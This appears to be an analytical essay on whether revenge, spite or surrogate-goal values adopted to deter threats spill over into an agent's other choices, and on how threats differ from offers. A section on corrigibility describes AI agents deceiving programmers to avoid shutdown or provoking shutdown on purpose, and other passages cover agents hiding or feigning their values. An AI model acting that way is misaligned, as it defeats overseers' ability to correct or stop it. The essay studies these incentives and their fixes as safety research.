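# Whether values adopted to resist threats stay confined to bargaining

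## Why an agent might change its values to resist threats

In bargaining theory, a threat is a statement that one party will harm another unless the other complies, where the harm itself would not benefit the threatener. Kidnappers, blackmailers, states and litigants all make threats. Targets can discourage threats by changing what they value. Others have less reason to threaten someone who is known to value revenge for its own sake or to find giving in unbearable. Humans can develop such traits only slowly and partially. A software agent that can modify its own goals could in principle add one in a single step, and researchers on advanced artificial intelligence have discussed that possibility since at least 2008.

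A value adopted to resist threats may not stay confined to bargaining. A desire to see thieves suffer may keep thieves away, but it may also affect how the agent treats people who have stolen nothing, or how it next edits its own goals.

### Threats and commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) argued that what distinguishes a threat is that the threatener says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, in Schelling's terms, because he would have reason to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser has to judge whether he would do it. Governments face the same problem because they do not want war and would fight only if they had to. As Schelling put it in *The Art of Commitment*, they need to demonstrate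 that they would have to.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making others expect a response that will harm them. If responding would be against the agent's interest when the time comes, deterrence needs a commitment, in the broad sense of anything that makes the response predictable anyway. Schelling's examples include a driver who goes too fast to stop and an authority that deliberately gives the power to punish to sadists. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), sort the methods of commitment into reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. An agent that gives itself a taste for revenge uses the second method. Like the authority in Schelling's example, it leaves the later decision about punishment to someone who likes punishing, in this case its own future self.

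### The base game

Suppose that Bob can take 10 from Alice. If he does, Alice can retaliate, which costs her 4 and costs Bob 20.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob leaves Alice alone | 0 | 0 |
| Bob takes 10, Alice does nothing | −10 | +10 |
| Bob takes 10, Alice retaliates | −14 | −10 |

When Alice decides whether to retaliate, she has already lost the 10, and retaliating would only raise her loss to 14. She therefore does not retaliate. Bob can predict this, so he takes the 10. Announcing beforehand that she will retaliate does not help Alice, because Bob knows she will not want to once he has taken the 10.

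The credibility of her threat depends on whether Bob expects her to carry it out, not on how much it would hurt him. Retaliation hurts him five times as much as it hurts her, but even if it hurt him five hundred times as much, she would still be comparing 14 with 10. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the common belief that a credible threat must hurt its target more than the threatener.

Now suppose Alice adds to her values so that, once someone has taken from her, each unit that person loses through her retaliation is worth 0.3 units to her. She would still lose 4 by retaliating against Bob, but she would value his loss at 6, so she would do it. If Bob knows this, he expects to end at −10 by taking and at 0 by not taking, so he leaves her alone. Alice never retaliates, so she doesn't lose the 4, and by her original values the change leaves her 10 better off.

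The added value has to be large enough to make retaliation worthwhile. Any weight above 0.2 works in this game. With a weight of 0.1, retaliation would bring a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, so Bob could ignore the added value. Schelling made the same point about the penalties people set for breaking their own commitments. If a penalty is too small, it is only a loss they impose on themselves.

Bob can be deterred without being certain that Alice will retaliate. If he thinks she will retaliate with probability *p*, taking the 10 gives him 10 − 20*p* on average, so he holds off when *p* is above one half. Alice also takes a risk, because Bob may blunder or misread her and take the 10 anyway. Schelling noted that anyone who commits to a threat must consider that the other side may not heed it. If Bob takes the 10 with probability *q* despite her change, she loses 14*q* on average by her old values,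 whereas without the change she would certainly lose 10. By those values, the change is therefore worth making as long as *q* is below 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

In this game Bob takes without asking, so the only threat is Alice's threat to retaliate. The arithmetic is the same if Bob instead threatens Alice to make her hand over the 10 and she can punish him afterwards.

### The presumption against changing one's goals

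A goal-directed agent generally has a reason to protect its final goals, the things it values for their own sake, because changed goals would serve its present ones worse. This tendency is usually called goal-content integrity. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain it with a machine that wants only paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since the machine has not yet switched, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it is likely to prefer the old goal.

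The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which describes tendencies that Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion, and would then act against everything it had cared about. He concluded that AI systems will want to preserve their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is to them.

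*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the presumption that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It argues that an agent which abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of its goals. The case for Alice adding a taste for revenge holds either way, since it depends only on her preferring, by her present values, the future in which Bob leaves her alone. But if the argument is right, there is one less reason to expect the modified Alice to keep her new values.

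Omohundro allowed exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored utility function, or it might need the storage space that a large utility function takes up. He thought neither case likely. He was more interested in a case he credited to Carl Shulman, which is the general form of the base game. An agent in a conflict adds a term to its utility function that values retribution against someone who has harmed it, even when retribution also harms the agent, and then reveals its new preferences to the other side. Omohundro added that the opponent must believe the revelation, which "introduces additional complexities". Miller and colleagues quote this passage from his 2008 paper in full.

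### When the exception holds

Miller and colleagues, who write about artificial general intelligence, give three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which an agent would want to change its utility function:

- it expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change;
- it cares how other agents will interact with it;
- its utility function is at least partly observable.

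They think a gain, judged by the agent's old values, is probably necessary and sufficient for the agent to change them. They expect such a gain only where other agents matter and can see some of what the agent values.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes do better by its old values, U, if it changes them. This seems paradoxical, because if new values would make the agent behave in a way that scores higher by U, it could behave that way and keep U. They answer that the better behaviour sometimes includes the act of changing U. Their example is a villain with a gun and a neuroscanner, who can see what his victim values and will shoot unless those values change. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) has a similar case, in which a more powerful machine reads a paperclip maximiser's source code and orders it to care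 about ecosystems instead. A victim who keeps the old values cannot satisfy either demand, however it behaves.

Bob makes no demand about Alice's values, but he responds to them. If Alice merely resolves to retaliate, her resolution gains her nothing, because Bob can see that retaliating would still lower her payoff by 4.

This argument assumes that Alice chooses each action by its expected consequences. An agent that instead chooses a whole policy in advance and follows it could retaliate without wanting revenge. Baumann notes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that such agents, which follow updateless decision theory, would not need to modify themselves. Miller and colleagues mention that the choice of decision theory is relevant to blackmail but set the question aside.

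An agent has this reason to change its values only if it needs to care about how others behave. Miller and colleagues expect that a system that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably keep its values as they were. For agents that do have to worry about others, reputation can provide some of the same benefit as changing values, since an agent that deals with the same people repeatedly may keep a promise that is against its immediate interest in order to protect later dealings. Miller and colleagues doubt that reputation is always enough. The gain from one betrayal may be too large, and the ability to self-modify weakens reputation, because an agent that has publicly broken its word can regain trust by editing its values. Others will then rely less on its fear of losing its reputation.

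An agent might let others observe its values by showing its code, or a community of agents might submit to a common program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else about them. An agent's conduct can also reveal its values. But by its old values, the agent would do better still if others believed it had changed when it hadn't, because it would have the deterrent without ever having to act on the new desire. Other agents will understand this incentive and look for evidence that is hard to fake, which may push the agent to change its values more than the base game requires.

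### Four kinds of change

Revenge is only one of the values Alice might add. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, defines spite in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as an intrinsic motivation, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other agents' preferences. Generalized spite is directed at others at large. Vengefulness is narrower, an intrinsic desire to harm those who the agent believes have wronged it or broken some norm. The group distinguishes vengefulness from deciding to punish for instrumental reasons, which requires no such desire.

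Generalized spite differs from vengefulness in its scope condition, the part of an added value that specifies when it applies. Suppose that in the base game Alice values each unit Bob loses at 0.3, whatever he has done, and that she can give up 4 at any time to make him lose 20. She will do so even if he has left her alone, because his loss is worth 6 to her. Bob now ends at −20 if he behaves well and at −10 if he takes the 10, so he takes it. Generalized spite can deter only if something else, such as a lack of opportunity, stops Alice from acting on it against people who leave her alone.

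An aversion to giving in affects a different decision, the victim's choice of whether to pay. It has no effect in the base game, where Bob takes the 10 without asking. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which the victim can refuse, told here with the roles reversed. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Bob has a button that would destroy all of Alice's money at a cost to himself of $500. He demands $1,000. If Alice is sure that he would press the button, paying saves her $9,000. But if she comes to dislike paying by more than the equivalent of $9,000, she will refuse anyway. If Bob knows this, he can expect to gain nothing from the threat and to lose $500 if he carries it out. The paper by Miller and colleagues opens with a story in which a machine does much the same, giving itself "enormous disutility from ever giving in to blackmail" and making sure that potential blackmailers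 know. An agent can have this value without wishing Bob any harm, but it needs some way to tell blackmail from ordinary hard bargaining.

A surrogate goal leaves Bob's incentives roughly the same but changes what he threatens. Alice adopts a strong concern for something harmless, hoping that threats will target it instead of her life or money. Baumann's example is a wish to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alice may still pay when Bob threatens to make one, but if he carries out the threat, he harms nothing she originally cared about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build surrogate goals into language-model agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

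Baumann uses "threatener-hostile" for changes that make threats less attractive, such as a firm commitment not to give in or an intrinsic concern for punishing extortionists. He warns that threateners may punish such changes to discourage them. The punishment would harm Alice's original goals, since these are what she cares about while deciding whether to change. He allows that threatener-hostile changes might turn out to be valuable despite this risk.

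### What counts as spillover

Baumann also requires that a surrogate goal not interfere with the agent's other goals when nobody is making a threat. This requirement applies equally well to the other three changes, and it raises two questions. The first is which of Alice's ordinary choices come out differently when no threat is present. The second is which later changes to her own values she will now make but would have refused before, or the reverse. She will use her new values to judge any further change, so a small addition could matter a good deal over a long chain of changes.

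Spillover is any effect that a value adopted for bargaining has on choices outside the situations it was adopted for. Alice can foresee some of it. Miller and colleagues assume that an agent with changed values will occasionally act worse by the standards of its past values. Suppose Alice expects that, if Bob ever robs her, resentment will make her turn down profitable business with him afterwards. She can estimate the lost profit, weigh it against the 10 she hopes to protect, and still decide to change her values.

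It is different if she comes to enjoy the losses of people who never took anything from her, without having planned or wanted to. Only this is value drift in the strict sense, a change in what an agent values that its earlier self did not intend or would not endorse. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a human parallel. Vengeful feelings may have arisen because they deter, yet people sometimes take revenge out of all proportion. The group thinks this could plausibly be because the trait failed to generalise as deterrence would require.

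If Alice refuses Bob's business, an observer cannot always tell from her conduct whether she is accepting a loss she foresaw or acting on resentment that has spread beyond its original purpose. The answer depends on what she expected and would have endorsed before her values changed. A trained AI system may have no such earlier self to consult. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that training could select for spite because it works as a commitment device, without anyone having chosen it. In that case, the closest thing to an earlier intention is whatever the developers were trying to build.

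## How an added taste for revenge changes choices outside the threat

Alice's utility function can include a taste for revenge in two natural ways. The reward form, used in the base game, adds utility when she harms someone who has wronged her. The penalty form subtracts utility when a wrong goes unavenged. Both make her retaliate, and her behavior after a theft doesn't reveal which form she has. But they differ in how she regards the theft itself, and so in what she does before any theft occurs.

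### Rewarding revenge

Let *d* be Alice's loss from a theft, *c* her loss from retaliating, *h* the harm she does by retaliating, and λ the value she puts on each unit of that harm. In the base game, *d* is 10, *c* is 4 and *h* is 20. She will retaliate only if λ exceeds *c*/*h*, which is 0.2.

Theft and revenge together are worth λ*h* − *c* − *d* to her, and peace is worth 0. She prefers theft followed by revenge to peace if λ is above (*c* + *d*)/*h*, which is 0.7. If λ is between 0.2 and 0.7, she will retaliate but would still rather Bob left her alone.

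A weight of 0.3 is within these limits when the loss is 10. When the loss is 1, the upper limit falls to 5/20, or 0.25, so 0.3 is too high. Alice loses 1, spends 4 on revenge and gets 6 worth of enjoyment from it, so she comes out 1 ahead. With these numbers, revenge always leaves her 2 better off than doing nothing, so she will welcome any theft of less than 2.

The upper limit also depends on her means of revenge. Suppose Alice acquires a weapon that does Bob 60 of harm for the same cost of 4. The limit for a loss of 10 is now 14/60, or about 0.23. With the same values as before, she would now be pleased to have Bob take the 10.

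An agent that welcomes being wronged has a reason to provoke it. Alice might leave something worth 1 where Bob will see it, hoping he takes it. If Bob knows about her taste for revenge, he expects to gain 1 by taking it and lose 20 if she retaliates, so he will leave it alone unless he thinks the chance of retaliation is below one in twenty. Alice can benefit only from people who do not foresee her retaliation, which gives her a motive to hide a trait she adopted for others to see. By her old values, each successful trap leaves her 5 worse off.

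Hiding her taste for revenge can leave her worse off even by her new values. If Bob does not know about it, he may take the 10 as well, which leaves her at −8 after she has avenged it. She would need more than eight petty revenges to make up for one serious theft. Her motive to hide the trait is therefore strongest if she can conceal it from everyone except dangerous people.

Baumann describes a similar reversal for surrogate goals. Once Alice has adopted one, she would rather nobody knew, because the knowledge invites threats, so it is easier for her to announce the change before she makes it. With a taste for revenge, the incentive is instead to feign or exaggerate it. *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009), an economic model of how such a taste could survive evolution, cites Samuelson's point that evolution favours those who can fake or overstate it. Someone trying to work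 out Alice's values therefore has to allow for her hiding a surrogate goal and for her feigning or exaggerating a taste for revenge.

How much a taste for revenge changes other choices depends largely on how fast the satisfaction grows with the harm. In Friedman and Singh's model, one player decides whether to trust another. If she does, he can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or defect, which gives him 2 and her −1. She can then punish him. Her satisfaction from doing *h* units of harm is *v* times the natural logarithm of *h*, so each further unit pleases her less. If each unit lowers her own payoff by *k*, she inflicts *v*/*k* units and gives up *v* in total. He cooperates if he expects the punishment for defecting to take more than 1 from him, which happens when *v* is greater than *k*.

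For an avenger only just above that level, *h* is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. She punishes, but she gets almost no satisfaction from it and doesn't want the other player to defect. With *k* at one half, she would prefer betrayal to cooperation only once *v* reached about 2.8, more than five times the level needed to deter. The gap between those two levels is much smaller with Alice's straight-line reward.

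### Penalizing an unavenged wrong

In the penalty form, Alice loses μ if a wrong against her goes unavenged. Suppose μ is 5. If Bob takes the 10, she ends at −15 if she does nothing and −14 if she retaliates, so she retaliates. She would do the same for any μ above 4.

Under this form she never wants anyone to rob her. A theft costs her the 10 plus either the penalty or the cost of revenge, however large μ is, so she has no reason to leave bait. But a theft now costs her 14 instead of 10, so she will pay more to prevent one. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a stranger will rob her. Disabling him used to be worth up to 2.5 to her and is now worth up to 3.5. If it costs 3, she will now do it, even though three in four such strangers would not have robbed her.

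She will also avoid people she used to deal with. Suppose a partnership is worth 3 to Alice, but there is a one in four chance that her partner will take 10 from her. Before she acquired a taste for revenge, she would have expected to gain 0.5. Now she expects to lose 0.5, so she declines, even though the partner may be honest.

It is unclear whether Alice's earlier self would regret this spillover. If Alice is going to retaliate, a robbery by Bob will lose her 14 by her old values, 10 from the theft and 4 from the revenge, which costs the same whether or not she enjoys it. Her earlier self would have wanted the extra caution from someone with that commitment. The reward form makes her too careless. With λ at 0.3, she counts a theft as a loss of 8, so she will pay only 8 for a lock that is worth 14 by her old values. The penalty form makes her too cautious when she cannot reach the thief,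 because she then counts the loss as 15, although it is only 10 by her old values.

Deterrence can also reduce the total Alice spends on protection. Without a taste for revenge, theft is certain in the base game, and she would pay up to 10 to prevent it. If the penalty form reduces the chance of theft to one in ten, she will pay at most 1.4. The added value makes her more cautious about each remaining risk, but there may be far fewer risks. If potential thieves cannot observe what she values, it does not deter them, and she gets only the extra caution.

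### Mistakes and preparations

Alice may not know who robbed her. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *r* that it was Bob, and that harming an innocent person brings her no satisfaction. In the reward form with λ at 0.3, she expects to gain 6*r* from revenge on Bob and loses 4 by carrying it out, so she takes revenge if *r* is above two thirds. With λ at 0.6, she does so if *r* is above one third. That weight is still below the limit of 0.7 at which she would start to welcome the theft, yet she would punish Bob even in some cases where he is more likely innocent than guilty.

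The penalty form does the same if μ is large. When μ is 5, Alice waits until she is 80 per cent sure she has the culprit before punishing, but when μ is 50 she will act on a suspicion of 8 per cent. These figures assume that punishing the wrong person leaves the offence unavenged. The problem is worse if the added term depends on what Alice believes rather than on what happened, because she then gains by persuading herself that she has found the culprit.

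These errors also weaken the deterrent. If Bob might be punished even when he hasn't stolen, he has less to lose by stealing. In the base game, he refrains from stealing only if theft raises his chance of punishment by more than one half. If Alice would punish an innocent Bob one time in five, she has to punish a guilty one more than seven times in ten to deter theft.

Bob may also take the 10 by accident. Friedman and Singh allow for people who intend to cooperate but oversleep or get stuck in traffic. In their model, more accidents of this kind tend to leave a vengeful person worse off, because she loses something each time she punishes and her vengefulness could not have prevented the accident.

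Alice will divert resources to revenge before anyone has wronged her. In the reward form, her current weapon is worth 2 to her each time a theft occurs. A weapon that does 60 of harm would be worth 14, so if she expects a theft with probability one tenth, she will give up as much as 1.2 to upgrade. By her old values, the upgrade is a waste if the smaller weapon already deters Bob. In the penalty form, she has no interest in doing more harm than it takes to avenge the wrong. But she will give up resources to reduce what she loses by taking revenge, since each unit saved there reduces her total loss from a theft by one unit.

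### Spite towards everyone

Under generalized spite, Alice counts each unit anyone else loses as a gain of 0.3 and each unit anyone else gains as a loss of 0.3. Bob offers her a trade that would bring her 3 and him 12. She values it at 3 − (0.3 × 12) = −0.6, so she refuses. No one has threatened her, and the trade would have left both of them better off, judged by the values she started with.

Alice turns down a trade only if the other side gains more than three and a third times what she does. If they can change the price, a trade that creates a total gain of 15 can still go ahead as long as she gets about 3.5 of it. Mild spite can therefore look like hard bargaining when prices are flexible. It destroys value when the terms are fixed, or when helping takes her little effort and benefits others a lot, as with giving directions to a stranger.

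Spite also affects how she weighs a fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a spiteful agent finds conflict "less subjectively costly" when it destroys both sides' resources, because the agent counts the other side's losses as a partial gain. Winning is also more rewarding for a spiteful agent, since the loser ends up with less.

Suppose Alice and Bob dispute 20 units. They could split them equally or fight, in which case each would lose 4 units and have an even chance of winning all 20. Alice is considering demanding 13, but she doesn't know whether Bob would agree or fight. Compared with the equal split, she gains 3 if he agrees and loses 4 on average if he fights, so without spite she makes the demand if she thinks the risk of a fight is below 43 per cent. With spite at 0.3, she also values each unit Bob loses at 0.3 units. His agreement is then worth 3.9 to her and a fight loses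 her only 2.8, so she makes the demand if she thinks the risk is below 58 per cent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that spite does not necessarily increase the expected harm from conflict. If Bob knows how Alice feels, he may concede sooner. The group worries about agents that, like Alice here, are uncertain of each other's bargaining policies. It also suggests that spite could keep well-intentioned AI systems from allying against dangerous ones.

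Vengefulness has none of these effects as long as nobody has wronged Alice. Once Bob wrongs her, the effect depends on what her taste for revenge covers. If she enjoys only the harm done by one act of retaliation, the effect ends with that act. If she dislikes everything that a wrongdoer gains, she treats Bob as a generally spiteful agent would, refusing his trades and taking larger risks of a fight with him. In many disputes each party thinks the other broke the rules first, so two vengeful agents could both see little loss in fighting.

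### The same problem with off switches

These incentives also appear in AI research on corrigible systems, which cooperate with attempts to correct them or shut them down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent that acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. In the second step, the agent pursues its normal goal unless they pressed the button, in which case it receives a fixed payoff for shutting down.

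Soares and colleagues proved that if that payoff is too low, the agent will accept some loss to make a button press less likely, for example by deceiving the programmers. If it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely. They point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) shows both effects in a small grid world. An agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere blocks such requests. An agent penalized for refusing requests makes a detour to block them, while one rewarded for accepting them loops back to trigger more. Alice disabling strangers under the penalty form resembles the first agent, and Alice leaving out bait resembles the second. The comparison is more than a loose analogy because, as *A Pedagogical Guide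 to Corrigibility* emphasizes, the 2015 results follow directly from maximizing expected utility and use no special feature of shutdown.

One objection comes from Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley with the same pattern. In the theorem, an agent will press its shutdown button if it prefers what follows a press, and will prevent a press if it prefers the alternative. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what results, and not about whether anyone tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent which respects human preferences would care about the tampering itself. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to, and need not try to stop him from giving the order.

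Alice could have a similar scruple. If she enjoys revenge only for wrongs she did nothing to invite, bait is useless to her. How far this helps depends on where the scruple comes from. Soares and colleagues criticize designs that add explicit penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains by deceiving will look for methods the definition does not cover. Similarly, if Alice's scruple is only a rule against bait added to her taste for revenge, she might get around it by no longer repairing her lock. If she disliked entrapping people before she acquired that taste, and the taste does not outweigh the dislike, she has no such reason to look for loopholes. Thorstad's argument supports confinement in an agent that had decent values to begin with, but gives little support for it in one that cares only about its own property.

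### Would compensating payments work?

The best-known repair is Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the designer adds a correction chosen so that the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one. The agent therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. The correction does not depend on what the agent does after the press, so it does not affect that later decision.

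This would go wrong if applied literally to Alice. In the reward form with λ at 0.3, theft followed by revenge is worth −8 to her, so the correction would add 8 for each theft. She would still retaliate but would no longer spend anything on locks. *Human Control* (2023) notes that an indifferent agent pursues its normal goal as if a shutdown instruction could not occur, and Alice would likewise act as if thieves did not exist. Programmers want an agent to be neutral about its shutdown button, but nobody adopts a taste for revenge in order to become neutral about theft.

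A smaller correction works better. The table shows how Alice values a loss of 10 under different terms and the most she would pay to prevent a theft that would otherwise be certain.

| Added term | Theft, no revenge | Theft and revenge | Would pay to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −14 | 10 |
| Reward, λ = 0.3 | −10 | −8 | 8 |
| Penalty, μ = 5 | −15 | −14 | 14 |
| Reward, plus 8 for each theft | −2 | 0 | 0 |
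| Reward, minus 2 for each theft | −12 | −10 | 10 |
| Reward, minus 6 for each theft | −16 | −14 | 14 |

Alice retaliates in every row except the top one. Deducting 2 for each theft cancels her profit from revenge and restores her original attitude to theft. This works for small losses too, because with the deduction a theft of 1 leaves her at −1. Deducting 6 makes her count a theft at its full cost of 14. This is the same as using a penalty form with μ = 6, so the penalty form is a reward form with a correction built in.

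The correction is hard to keep right. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says such balancing can work "for a single moment, but not much longer", because the agent's options change. If Alice gets the weapon that does 60 of harm, her profit on revenge rises from 2 to 14. If the deduction stays at 2, a theft of 10 leaves her 2 ahead, so she once again wants Bob to rob her.

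The correction could instead adjust itself. Soares and colleagues showed that when it does so in the shutdown case, the agent will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its ability to shut down, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose after someone presses the shutdown button. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery will not go to any trouble to make the machines stop when the button is pressed. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that the correction subtracts what the agent can achieve after a press, so sabotaging that outcome increases the correction by the same amount.

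An Alice with a self-adjusting deduction would likewise count a theft as −10 whether or not she was armed, so the deduction alone would leave her willing to sell her weapons for very little. But unlike the shutdown agent, she has another reason to keep them. If Bob can see that she is unarmed, he will take the 10, which she cares about. Her original goals therefore support keeping the deterrent for as long as others can observe it, so this failure matters less for revenge than for shutdown. The failure still occurs with anything thieves cannot see, such as whether the automated guard at her warehouse would in fact retaliate.

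Soares and colleagues found another problem, which they call managing the news. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it values its prospects at 10, because the button now stays unpressed only on heads, and the correction credits the agent with the same amount when the button is pressed. An Alice with full indifference would leave her door open whenever her harvest failed. The smaller deduction avoids this because it depends only on what revenge is worth to her and does not compensate her for other bad luck.

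Even a well-chosen correction does not cancel any incentive the agent's normal goal already gave it to press or disable the button, according to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). If a visible injury would win Alice sympathy from useful allies, she still has that reason to want one. The timing of the calculation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that if the correction is naively calculated from what the agent would expect on reaching the button, the agent may still have a reason to avoid the button.

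Hudson's own proposal changes the agent's reward. The agent can refuse updates without penalty, and it scores each action by how well its original goal would do if it refused, whether or not it does refuse. It also receives a small bonus for being willing to accept an update, even if no request ever arrives, so it gains nothing by triggering one. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, this makes nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. He reports that the method worked in grid worlds and, when applied through prompts, reduced evasive behaviour in language models.

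The equivalent for Alice would be a small reward in every period, including the peaceful ones, for being ready to retaliate. She would then have no reason to set bait. The fit is imperfect, though, because each of her ordinary actions would be scored as if she were not going to retaliate. If it were therefore also scored as if Bob had nothing to fear, she would keep paying for locks that her reputation had made unnecessary.

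### When little changes

Most of the effects above shrink as Alice's taste for revenge gets closer to the minimum that deterrence needs. With λ at 0.21 in the base game, revenge leaves her only 0.2 better off than doing nothing, so she welcomes only thefts smaller than that. She counts a theft of 10 as a loss of 9.8, and she won't punish Bob unless she is about 95 per cent sure he did it. If thefts are also rare because the deterrent works, the term will hardly ever affect what she does.

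Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, estimate the material loss this causes, using the same trust game with a small rate *e* at which people act otherwise than they intended. A player just vengeful enough to deter defection ends up with a material payoff of about 1 − 2*e*, while one with no taste for revenge gets about −*e*, since nobody cooperates with her. If *e* is 2 per cent, these payoffs are about 0.96 and −0.02. They leave out any pleasure in revenge, so they are a fair measure of the change by the values held before it. Vengefulness beyond the minimum increases the loss from each accident and brings no further benefit.

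Limiting when the change applies could confine it further. Baumann suggests that a surrogate goal might stay inactive until a threat triggers it. If Alice's taste for revenge appeared only once Bob had robbed her, she would judge everything by her old values until then. She would see a theft as a loss of 14 and would have no reason to leave bait, buy a bigger weapon than she needed or hide what she was like. The taste would also have to disappear once she had retaliated. Otherwise a single theft would turn her into the Alice of the reward form, who hopes that someone will steal something small.

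However, a weight that barely deters Bob fails if revenge becomes slightly more costly. With λ at 0.21, Alice retaliates only if it costs her no more than 4.2, so Bob can hire a guard who raises the cost to 5 and then take the 10 without retaliation. To deter him when revenge costs as much as 8, she needs a weight above 0.4. With that weight, she will welcome any theft of less than 4 whenever revenge costs the usual 4.

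## Telling a threat from an ordinary offer

In the base game, Alice can tell when someone has wronged her because she has lost 10 of what she owned. A threat is harder to recognise because nothing has happened yet, and Bob may say that he is only doing business. If Alice adds a value that applies only to people who threaten her, its scope will depend on how she defines a threat. If her definition is too broad, the value will also affect dealings that her earlier self regarded as ordinary trade.

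### Eighty dollars, fifty dollars and a coffee

Miller and colleagues describe a negotiation in which two agents must agree how to split $100 and get nothing if they fail. An agent that would find anything under $80 unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both leave with nothing. Facing such an agent seems close to facing a blackmailer, but Miller and colleagues ask how it differs from facing someone who reasonably asks for $50, or a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. They conclude that an agent could not easily make itself averse to giving in to blackmail while staying willing to, for example, bribe some of its enemies into an alliance.

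The wording of a demand isn't enough to show whether it is a threat or an ordinary offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion describes conditional threats and offers as having the same structure, since in both, one party will do something if and only if the other does something else. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a company selling a life-saving drug.

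Schelling's criterion, that a threat is something the speaker would rather not carry out, also gives odd results. Suppose Bob demands $80 of $100 and Alice holds out for an equal split. Bob would rather have $50 than nothing, so his demand counts as a threat. But asking for $50 would also count as a threat if Alice insisted on keeping $60, because Bob would rather have $40 than nothing. The barista might gain from selling one latte for $3 if it costs her $1 to make, but she refuses because her other customers would start to haggle. If Alice ignores such reasons, she will see a threat in almost any firm price.

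Whether Bob's demand is a threat can also depend on something Alice cannot see. If another partner has promised him $80, he loses nothing by walking away, and by making the demand he is only telling her what he can get elsewhere.

### Choosing a baseline

Most recent philosophical work on the problem starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his analysis, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes some action less attractive, and the other doesn't take that action, partly for that reason. Coercion in this sense has to succeed, so an agent that never gives in is never coerced. Alice therefore needs to recognise the threat itself before she decides how to respond.

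Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it has worse consequences than refusing would normally have. A robber who says he will hurt people unless they hand over their wallets is making a threat, because people who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt. A travel agent who asks for payment is making an offer, since going without a holiday is the normal result of not paying for one.

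This comparison separates the $80 demand from the $50 one. If strangers usually split money equally, Alice would normally end up with $50 after refusing to give up $80. Under Bob's ultimatum, she gets nothing if she refuses, so it is a threat. If she refused to give up even $50, she would normally end up without a deal, so Bob makes her no worse off by insisting on half. But the result depends on local habits, and if Alice moved to a place where everyone demanded $80 and meant it, the same demand would be an ordinary offer.

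Another difficulty is that "normal" can mean what usually happens (the statistical baseline) or what ought to happen (the moral baseline). Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason, and who one day promises not to beat him the next day if and only if the slave performs some task. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that this proposal is an offer on the statistical baseline, because the slave was going to be beaten anyway, but a threat on the moral baseline, because nobody should beat him or own him. Nozick's solution was to use the baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one.

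Michael Gorr replied that if the recipient's preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should matter in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that ordinary dismissals and disconnections would then count as coercive, because workers would like pay without work and customers would like free electricity. An agent that used its own wishes as the baseline would see a threat whenever someone charged it for something.

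Alan Wertheimer, in his 1987 book on coercion, is the most prominent defender of a moral baseline, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that there are several useful baselines and that the choice depends on what is at issue. On his moral test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights. It is coercive if she also has no reasonable choice but to comply. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, shows the appeal of this approach with two pharmacists. One is in private practice and sells a medicine for a reasonable $50. The other has a publicly funded post that requires him to dispense it free, and he demands a $50 kickback. The patient must pay $50 either way, but she already had a right to the medicine only at the public pharmacy. If every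 public pharmacist in town takes kickbacks, the demand counts as an offer on the statistical baseline, as in the slave owner's case.

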